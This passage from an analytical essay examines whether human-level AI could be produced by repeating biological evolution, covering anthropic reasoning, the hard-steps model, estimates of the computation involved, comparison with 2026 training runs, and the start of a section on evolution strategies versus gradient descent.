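Under the SSA, she starts by giving heads and tails equal probability. On heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, while on tails only ten people in a thousand are, or 1 percent. Her room number is 100 times as probable on heads, so the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.

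Under the SIA, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads before she sees the number on her door, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

Applied to evolution, the SSA confirms the worry about selection effects. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, in both scenarios, so human existence doesn't favor either Hard or Non-hard Intelligence. Under the SIA, human existence strongly favors Non-hard Intelligence, which produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Someone who began with even odds should end up thinking it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, and ordinary evidence could hardly outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom say that if everything else made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion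 times as probable, a believer in the SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

Shulman illustrates the appeal of the SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call has good reason to think the coin landed tails. Defenders of the SIA think existing is like getting the call. The comparison is open to doubt, because a person who isn't called still exists and can notice that, whereas if someone never exists, there is no one who has been left out.

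Each assumption has awkward consequences. The SSA's results depend on the choice of reference class, but it gives no rule for choosing one. If the woman in the numbered room includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms in her reference class, even the SSA leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. And someone who treated Earth as a random draw from all planets with life, instead of all planets with civilisations, would take human existence as strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the SIA, anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that such a world is the actual one, even with almost no evidence for it.

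In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) proposes using neither and instead conditioning on everything one knows except which observer one is. Shulman and Bostrom treat his approach as similar to the SIA, so it isn't a neutral way to choose between the two.

The SIA also doesn't imply that intelligence is as easy as possible to evolve. It counts only observers who see what we see, including an old planet and a sky without visible aliens. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find that theirs took 4.5 billion years, and if it arose everywhere, somebody might have settled Earth before humans appeared. The SIA favours easy evolution even less if computers can run conscious simulations of people, because a few advanced civilisations could then create nearly all the observers with our experiences, and making civilisations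 more common would add few more. For these reasons Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with anything like 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who reject the SIA have to look at the details of evolutionary history. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened more than once or in other lineages. It therefore does little to weaken the evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability.

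The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. After probing the bowl and retreating to its lair several times, the octopus comes out, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

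Crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The elephant lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, and some researchers rank elephants with the non-human great apes for tool use, number sense and empathy.

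Several lineages evolved complex learning or tool use, so these abilities can't have been very hard to evolve. Someone who didn't know about these animals might reasonably have guessed that such abilities were the main barrier to intelligence. The probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could be hard, so ruling out some of them should lower the total.

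However, the evidence covers only part of the evolution of intelligence. All these lineages inherited nervous systems, which evolved once, and they share the same planet and physics, so comparing crows with people can't show whether those depended on luck. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes developed in many lineages with very different anatomy, yet they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had.

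Research on bird brains suggests that the lineages share more than nervous systems in general. In mammals, much of thinking takes place in the cortex, a layered sheet. Anatomists used to think that the corresponding part of a bird's brain, in a region called the pallium, consisted of clusters without layers. *Conscious birds* describes imaging work that found layers, columns and repeated circuits there, but only in the areas that process the senses. According to *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a study of the visual pathway in birds, recent comparisons show that mammals, birds and reptiles have kept most of the same types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, while the excitatory neurons of the pallium have diverged. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*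 reports that researchers still disagree about which regions correspond to which.

Crow and human brains seem to be built partly from the same inherited parts. This makes the crow a less independent trial, because any luck in evolving those parts would have helped both lineages. The octopus is a better test because its lineage split from ours when brains barely existed.

These animals also don't show that the remaining steps to human-level intelligence are easy. A chess program beats every human player, but its methods don't extend to other tasks, and the same could be true of whatever lets an octopus open a jar. No other living species has reached human level. This might be because the last steps are hard, or because the first species to complete them prevents others from following. Humans have become the dominant tool-users and caused mass extinctions, and every other hominid species that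 might have competed with them is gone. Shulman and Bostrom note that if this is the usual pattern, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

### Picking locks against the clock

The dates of the main events in the history of life provide separate evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why intelligence evolved on the same timescale as the life of a star, although evolution and stellar physics are unrelated.

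Carter reasoned that the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence is probably either much shorter or much longer than a planet's habitable period, since a close match would be a coincidence. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared early in Earth's history. If it were much longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and the few exceptions would often produce it late in their habitable period. Humans did appear late, so Carter concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

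He supposed that the route includes a few "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the time available on the planet. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that shows how such steps would look afterwards. Someone has to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Normally the times taken would reveal which lock was which. But if everyone who tries has only one hour, and we hear only about those who succeed, the differences are harder to see. In one such success the times are 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the other three take similar times, though the hardest is a hundred times as hard as the easiest of the three. Even if the hardest lock had an expected time of a million years, it would take about a quarter of an hour in the successful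 runs.

This is because a very hard lock, if it opens within the hour, is equally likely to have opened at any moment in it. Several hard steps completed in sequence are like several random points in time, sorted into order. If there are *n* points, they divide the available time into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the last piece is the time left over at the end. With a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the average piece is 1.1 billion years, the time remaining, if *n* is 4.

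The same reasoning limits the number of steps. The chance that *n* random points all fall within the first four fifths of the period is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps that is 21 percent, the figure Hanson obtained for planets where intelligence appears as early as it did here. For twenty steps it is about 1 percent, and for a hundred about 2 in 10 billion. Intelligence could still depend on one or a few extremely improbable events, but not on hundreds in sequence. This matters for repeating the process, because hundreds of hard steps would probably have included many in the design of brains.

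Timing also limits how many hard steps could have occurred recently. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last one finished with the arrival of humans, the other four fall at random points in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them falls in the last 6 million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or half a percent. So there was probably at most one hard step after the split, though even one would be enough to defeat the evolutionary argument.

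The timing argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that evolution can keep attempting each step until it succeeds, but evolution may sometimes get only one chance. If the first nervous systems took over every available niche, and few possible designs could later scale up to human level, most planets would be stuck with a poor design, and the successful ones would show no unusual delay. Second, catastrophes might undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom think this would make Carter's model underestimate the number of hard steps, though not by much at plausible rates of disaster. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to include catastrophes.

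### Are there any hard steps?

Earlier work on Carter's argument had mostly assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number at four (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimated how long each would typically take. Their prior spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so an expected time between 1 and 10 billion years was as likely as one between 10 and 100 billion. They then updated on the dates in the fossil and genetic record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all four steps are completed in time.

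Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The size of that excess comes largely from the prior. As the expected time grows, the probability of the observed dates levels off above zero, for the same reason that the million-year lock looks like the ten-hour one. The dates can rule out very fast transitions, but we can't use them to distinguish a slow transition from an almost impossible one. If the prior has one order of magnitude near Earth's lifetime and a hundred above it, about 99 percent of the probability will be above it whatever the fossils show. They acknowledge that the upper limit is an assumption, and they defend large values by noting that a transition might need a rare combination of many elements at once.

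One of their examples is language. Some linguists hold that human thought depends on an operation called merge, which combines two items into a set and can be applied again to the result, producing sentences within sentences. If merge required a particular combination of genetic variants, none of them useful alone, selection could not have guided evolution towards it, as with Moravec's thirty choices when they aren't divided into stages. The step from ape to human could then be very hard. Others think that selection built language gradually, as it built the eye, in which case the step need not be so hard.

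Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also say that any of these would overturn their conclusion: much stronger prior confidence that the transitions are easy, evidence that they happened much earlier, signs that they happened more than once, or another explanation for the long delays. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) gives reasons to take the last two seriously.

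On their account, the delays came from the environment. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history to date had already passed. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but Earth probably had too little even for them until about 2.2 billion years ago. If each transition followed reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, people appeared late because Earth took a long time to become habitable for them.

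Mills and colleagues also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were really unique. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, descend from bacteria that complex cells acquired more than a billion years ago. Biologists long believed this had happened only once, but then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar parts from a different bacterial lineage about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them. An early success can also prevent later ones by occupying the niche or changing the environment, as photosynthesis did when it added oxygen to the air.

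Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that waiting for oxygen could explain any one delay, but not why the major transitions are roughly evenly spaced, or why the spacing is similar to the time Earth has left. He thinks this pattern would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He adds that if every transition was easy, something else must explain why we see no signs of other civilizations.

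The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average. With five random points, individual gaps typically vary by about 85 percent of the average gap. The five transitions that Mills and colleagues examine have an average gap of 0.84 billion years and a variation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, or between a quarter and a half of the average. So the record is, if anything, more regular than the model predicts. But five events that scientists picked out afterwards are weak evidence for or against it.

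His point that we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere is harder to answer, but it doesn't necessarily count against evolving AI. Intelligence could be rare because life almost never starts, and a programmer doesn't have to repeat the origin of life.

Astronomers may eventually be able to test the rival accounts. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding many such atmospheres would show that the early transitions are not hard, but it would not show whether the step from clever animal to human is hard unless astronomers also found signs of technology.

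### What survives

Someone who accepts the SIA would be nearly certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, almost regardless of the biological evidence. This strongly supports premise 2.

Under the SSA, the argument is weaker but still stands. Convergent evolution makes it unlikely that getting from primitive nervous systems to something like a crow or an octopus was very hard, and the timing makes it unlikely that there were many hard steps. Carter's reasoning is evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve, but that reasoning is much weaker if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen. Shulman and Bostrom judge that the evidence gives the premise "perhaps moderate support".

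Shulman distinguishes three possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open, and they have very different consequences for a project to evolve AI. Human-level intelligence may follow fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. In that case any extraordinary luck came earlier, in the origin of life or of complex cells, and a project that starts with artificial neurons can skip it. (A project at the minimal end of Hannun's scale, where even self-replication has to arise unaided, could not.)

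Alternatively, the luck may have been that the wormlike ancestor's brain plan was easy to extend. Engineers could then copy the feature that made it so from living animals instead of searching for it, if neuroscientists can identify it. Researchers who use simple artificial neurons might leave this feature out without noticing.

The last possibility is a hard step between clever animals and people. This is the worst case for evolutionary search, because the search would have to repeat that improbable step. If one planet in a million with crow-like animals produces human-level intelligence, a project that copied natural selection from that point would need about a million runs for each success, unless it found a better way to search. Under the SIA, the number of runs needed is very unlikely to be astronomically large, but the project would still need enough computing power for at least one.

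## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs premise 3b, that people will soon have computers fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection. Two published estimates of that work each multiply three quantities: the number of nervous systems alive at a typical moment, the operations per second needed to imitate each one, and the time since nervous systems first appeared. The totals range from about 10⁴¹ FLOP to more than 10⁵¹ FLOP, mostly because we don't know how closely a program would have to imitate a neuron.

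### Shulman and Bostrom count insects

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how many neurons exist at any time, starting with those of the roughly 10¹⁹ living insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Assigning every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly therefore gives a generous estimate of 10²⁴. They multiply this by ten to account for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

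The cost of each neuron depends on the model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a very simple one. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments cost thousands of times more again, and models that treat whole groups of neurons as single units cost much less. Shulman and Bostrom also want a billion years of evolution to finish in one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did. Their inputs then give these figures:

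| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10⁹ to 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The last column is the speed multiplied by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. It is better for comparisons because the total stays the same if the run takes ten years on a computer a tenth as fast.

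Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too low, apparently by mistake. Getting 10³¹ would mean simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes, and every model they list requires more than that.

The error affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of growth in computing power would not close the gap. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate brings a factor of about 10¹⁵, which would take the K computer to 10³¹ FLOP/s, almost exactly their published lower end. Their conclusion holds with the corrected lower end of 10³⁴. At the same rate, closing the gap would take about 120 years for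 the neuron model that needs the least computation and nearly 190 for the most detailed one.

### Cotra counts worms

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from 3 percent a year to 30. It compares several biological quantities that might indicate the answer. The largest is the "evolution anchor", the computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Using this anchor assumes that human designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection starting from a randomly connected net of a few dozen neurons.

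Animals separated from other complex life about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶. For the number of brains she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms, with somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²² alive at once. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Cotra allowed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. So:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

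At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the brains of today's seven billion or so people perform a total of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 10²⁵. But the human population has been that large for only a very small part of evolutionary history, and Cotra concluded that tiny animals were typical of that history.

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is close to the lowest total in the table above, 3 × 10⁴¹. The agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates count different animals and assume different amounts of computation per neuron. The best-studied nematode species has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, and all the worms together have 3 × 10²³ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom count 10²⁵ neurons, more than 30 times as many. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, theirs would need about 10⁴³ FLOP. Cotra's figure for the human brain implies much more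 computation, around 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴⁵. So 10⁴¹ is towards the low end of what these two sets of assumptions allow, even if the neurons don't have to be simulated realistically.

A million AI chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would still need about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations, which is more than 200 times the age of the universe.

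### Brains need a world to act in

Both estimates count only the computation needed to simulate neurons. A program that repeats evolution also has to simulate the animals' surroundings, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, compares this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose designers had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. A Go board takes almost no computation to simulate. Sempere could not say how large or detailed a world would have to be to produce intelligent life, and gave a range from the video game Minecraft to an Earth-like planet with a complex atmosphere.

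Sempere estimated from Minecraft's recommended hardware that running the game takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Giving a human-sized brain its own Minecraft world would add only 0.05 percent to Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. For a nematode, the same world would take as much computation as 50 million nematode brains. If each of the 10²¹ worms had its own world, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Leaving out the environment therefore matters most for very small animals, which account for most of the computation in Cotra's estimate. A project could avoid most of the extra computation by putting millions of creatures in each world, or by starting with larger brains.

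At the other end of Sempere's range, the computation required depends on the resolution of the simulated environment. Sempere mentions a supercomputer built for atmospheric simulation that runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than a hundred-millionth of what the worms' brains need. Simulating the whole Earth as coarsely as a weather forecast does would therefore hardly change the total, but it would not capture a worm's immediate surroundings. Suppose the program instead divided the top ten centimetres of the Earth's surface into one-millimetre cubes and spent 1,000 operations per second on each. The 5 × 10²² cubes would require 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, five times as much as the brains. Even this would be too coarse to distinguish a nematode's head from its tail, because a nematode is only about a millimetre long. Cubes a tenth as wide would require at least a thousand times more computation.

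Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that evolution had a physically realistic environment without having to simulate it, and that simulating one accurately down to the microphysics would be utterly infeasible. But they doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature, and think an artificial one that rewarded abstract reasoning could well be more efficient. They also consider giving the creatures robot bodies, which would remove the need to simulate an environment. Because robots act in real time, however, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important steps in evolution might then take millions of years.

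Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, pointed out that its force depends entirely on how much computation was omitted. An extra 10% would be negligible given the model's uncertainty, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10¹⁰ would be a disaster. Nobody seems to have narrowed this down. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review that grew out of a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed for the environment but gave up because they made too little progress.

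Ahuja and Schmidt instead based their estimate on energy. Living things cannot have done more computation than their energy supply allowed, so converting the solar energy that reached Earth into operations gives an upper bound. An earlier estimate used the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Since no animal comes near that limit, Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain and, alternatively, of the whole human body. The brain's efficiency gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and the body's gave 2 × 10⁴⁰, both a little below Cotra's figure.

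These bounds depend on biology more than they appear to. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If all of it powered brains that each did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, they would perform more than 10⁴⁷ operations in 600 million years. A bound near 10⁴¹ therefore requires a further reduction of more than a millionfold, perhaps because so little sunlight ends up as food for animals, and the bound can be no more certain than that reduction. A limit on what organisms computed is also of little help with Sempere's problem, because wind, water and soil followed the laws of physics without using any animal's energy, but a computer would have to use operations to simulate them.

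Cotra notes that she also left out the evolution of whatever came before true neurons. She left out the DNA of early animals too, which might take more computation to simulate than their few nerve cells. If evolution needed a million planets for each success, 10⁴¹ FLOP would become 10⁴⁷.

### What a project could leave out

The largest part of evolution that engineers could skip is cell chemistry. Computers run on electricity, so engineers would not need to evolve the molecules that supply a cell with energy, although that may have taken up much of the selection on Earth. Simulating the world's bacteria and similar single cells, of which there are about 5 × 10³⁰, at just one FLOP/s each would take half a million times as much computation as all of Cotra's worms. But both estimates already leave this out by counting only neurons, so skipping it would not lower them further. Leaving it out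 may also not be entirely safe. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, in the way the genome is organised. A project that skipped those would have to design a good genetic encoding itself.

Repeating evolution could take less computation than the published totals if the search were more efficient than nature's. Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection acted on other traits, as when parasites and immune systems kept evolving in response to each other. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and made no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A programmer could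 select for problem-solving alone, screen out changes known to be fatal, and arrange tests in order of difficulty so that the population keeps improving.

Simulating smaller populations would also reduce the computation needed. Cotra notes that the number of animals alive depends on how many a habitat can feed, not on how many an efficient search would use. Most of the worms and insects in the two estimates were not our ancestors and affected our evolution only as part of the environment.

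How much computation a smaller population saves depends on what limited evolution. Suppose the next improvement needs a mutation that occurs once in 10¹⁵ births. Among 10²¹ worms it appears a million times in every generation, when one appearance would be enough (ignoring the risk that it dies out by chance). A population of 10¹⁵ would produce it just as soon with a millionth of the computation. A population of 10⁹ would need about a million generations, and so the same 10¹⁵ births. Below 10¹⁵, then, shrinking the population makes the search take more generations without saving computation. If evolution was instead limited by the number of generations that selection needs to build on earlier changes, shrinking the population further would continue to save computation.

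Shorter tests could also reduce the computation needed. Shulman and Bostrom think a good fitness function might evaluate a creature in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain for its whole natural life. If an animal lives for a year and can be assessed in five minutes, the saving is a factor of about 100,000. This works for reflexes and simple puzzles, but it's less clear that it works for learning, which Cotra thought evolution may have selected over whole lifetimes. If the ability that matters is picking up a new skill over several months, a five-minute test can't measure it directly, though researchers might find shorter tasks that predict it.

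Shulman and Bostrom tried to add all this up and could not. They write that for all anyone knows the savings might amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to three of the starting figures, that gives:

| Starting estimate | Total FLOP | After saving 5 orders | After saving 10 | After saving 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 10³¹ | 10¹⁶ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³⁹ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
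| Shulman and Bostrom, many compartments | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The results differ by a factor of more than 10³⁰, and more of the uncertainty comes from the savings than from the neurons. We can rule out part of the table from experience. A single modern AI chip can perform 10¹⁶ operations in under a minute and 3 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so if known methods of evolutionary search could produce a mind with that little computation, someone would have found out by now. Saving 25 orders of magnitude from the lower starting figures would therefore require ideas that nobody has had yet. The rest of the table is hard to rule out.

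This leaves premise 3b without support. Shulman and Bostrom say that the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends crucially on efficiency gains from clever search, perhaps as many as thirty orders of magnitude. Without an estimate, they say, one has to fall back on the broader argument from problem difficulty.

### A ceiling or a forecast?

Some critics think we can learn nothing about AI from such calculations. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an imaginary argument with Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues that brains, evolution and computers use resources too differently for us to infer how much one will need from how much another needed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would infer that AI should appear once engineers can supply a computer with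 20 watts. In his view, the computation needed to build a mind depends on what the builders know, and might range from a tiny amount with a good enough method to more than is available with a bad one.

The main reply is that Cotra meant her largest figure, the evolution anchor, as a rough upper limit rather than a prediction. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of her method but still finds it useful for setting limits. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, he calls the evolution anchor "a particularly conservative soft upper bound". Cotra thought there was about a 10 percent chance that training transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than the evolution anchor. She could see a case for 25 percent, but not for 50 or more. Her other anchors were far lower, with central estimates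 between about 10²⁸ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late, which is compatible with her figure being an upper bound. Later events also suggest that her dates were too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective, credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from larger training runs, but finds that her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible.

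The upper limit is uncertain and may be too low, because it leaves out the environment and any planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence. Even a large error in it, though, would have only a modest effect on forecasts. Suppose someone knew only that the required computation lay between 10²⁶ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and spread their probability evenly over those 15 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude would get about 7 percent. If the upper limit were 10⁵¹ FLOP instead, each would get 4 percent. Raising the limit by a factor of ten billion would therefore reduce the chance that the requirement is just above the present level by less than half.

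Treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper bound does not help the proposal to evolve a mind, however. A forecaster can use the bound to conclude that AI by some route will probably take less computation, but anyone who takes the evolutionary route will need as much as that route requires. The reply to Yudkowsky gives no reason to think this is less than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### What training costs now

Companies usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models, but Anthropic disclosed some of its figures in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has since clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage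 of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A commenter there thinks the largest models may have used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a factor of three makes little difference to this comparison.

Cotra's estimate is 15 orders of magnitude larger than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the corrected range from Shulman and Bostrom is 15 to 26 orders larger. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the world's nervous systems, such a run would cover the computation in ten seconds of evolution.

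Cotra made a similar comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II at a high level. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, or a hundredth of a second of evolution at the same rate. If machine learning were only as efficient as natural selection, she wrote, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and like jellyfish. She took this as evidence that people can do much better than evolution, and the evidence is far stronger now. The comparison isn't quite fair, because natural selection didn't favor skill at StarCraft, but recent models have a much wider range of abilities than AlphaStar had.

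Today's training runs use an amount of computation closer to that of a single human lifetime of learning than to that of evolution. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in such a run. In 2020 she doubted that transformative AI would take so little computation, partly because companies could already afford that much and had not built it.

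The gap looks larger than it is for two reasons. The figure for evolution includes every failure, whereas the figure for a model covers only the final run, not the experiments through which researchers learned how to do it. Even if those experiments took 10,000 times as much computation as the final run, the total would be 10³⁰ FLOP, still 11 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate. The second reason is harder to quantify. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved and whose knowledge took thousands of years to accumulate. In a sense the models start with the results of evolution, so 10²⁶ FLOP does not measure how much computation it would take to produce intelligence from nothing.

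With those reservations, present systems show that engineers can reach a high level of ability with less computation than evolution used. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the computation required depends on the method. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so the amount needed for a given ability is still changing. The evolutionary route still requires as much computation as before, because the savings came from a different method and starting point. To match a 2026 training run, a project that evolved a mind from the first nerve cells would have to reduce the computation Cotra estimates by 15 orders of magnitude, and by more if its creatures needed a detailed world to live in.

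## Why a fitness score teaches less than a gradient

Evolution needed far more computation than a modern training run partly because each trial gives selection so little information. If a candidate with a billion changed parameters scores better than its parent, the score doesn't show which changes helped. Gradient descent uses backpropagation, which runs the network forwards and then works backwards through it to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. Both passes together take only about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

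### Estimating a slope from scores

An evolution strategy makes up for this by averaging over many trials:

1. Start with the current parameters, θ, a list of *d* numbers.
2. Make *N* candidates by adding noise to every parameter. Candidate *i* is θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of *d* random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Score each candidate and subtract the parent's score (or, more often, the average score of the population). Call the difference Fᵢ.
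4. Average the perturbations, weighted by their scores: (1/*N*) Σ (Fᵢ/σ) εᵢ. Move θ a short way in that direction.

Perturbations that raised the score pull θ towards them, and those that lowered it push θ away. Suppose there are two parameters, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, and the fitness function is 3*a* + *b*. The true slope is (3, 1). With σ = 0.1, four trials might go like this:

| Perturbation ε | Change in score F | (F/σ) × ε |
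|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | (2, −2) |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.05 | (0.25, −0.5) |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.35 | (1.75, 7) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.4 | (4, 4) |
| Average | | (2, 2.125) |

The estimate points uphill but overstates the effect of *b*, mainly because the third perturbation happened to change *b* a lot. Such errors cancel over many trials. For *a*, the weighted average tends towards 3 times the average of εₐ², plus the average of εₐ times ε_b. The first average is 1 and the second is 0, so the result tends towards 3, which is correct.

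The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 0.88, but it gets much worse as the number of parameters grows. Let *g* be the true slope of a linear fitness function and |*g*| its length. Each F/σ is then |*g*| times *u*, the distance that the perturbation happens to go along *g*. Along *g*, the weighted perturbation is |*g*|*u*², which averages |*g*|. In any direction at right angles to *g*, it is |*g*|*u* times an unrelated random number. That averages zero in the long run, but after *N* trials it is typically still off by |*g*|/√*N*. There are *d* − 1 such directions, and by Pythagoras their errors add up to a length of |*g*|√((*d* − 1)/*N*). The cosine is therefore about

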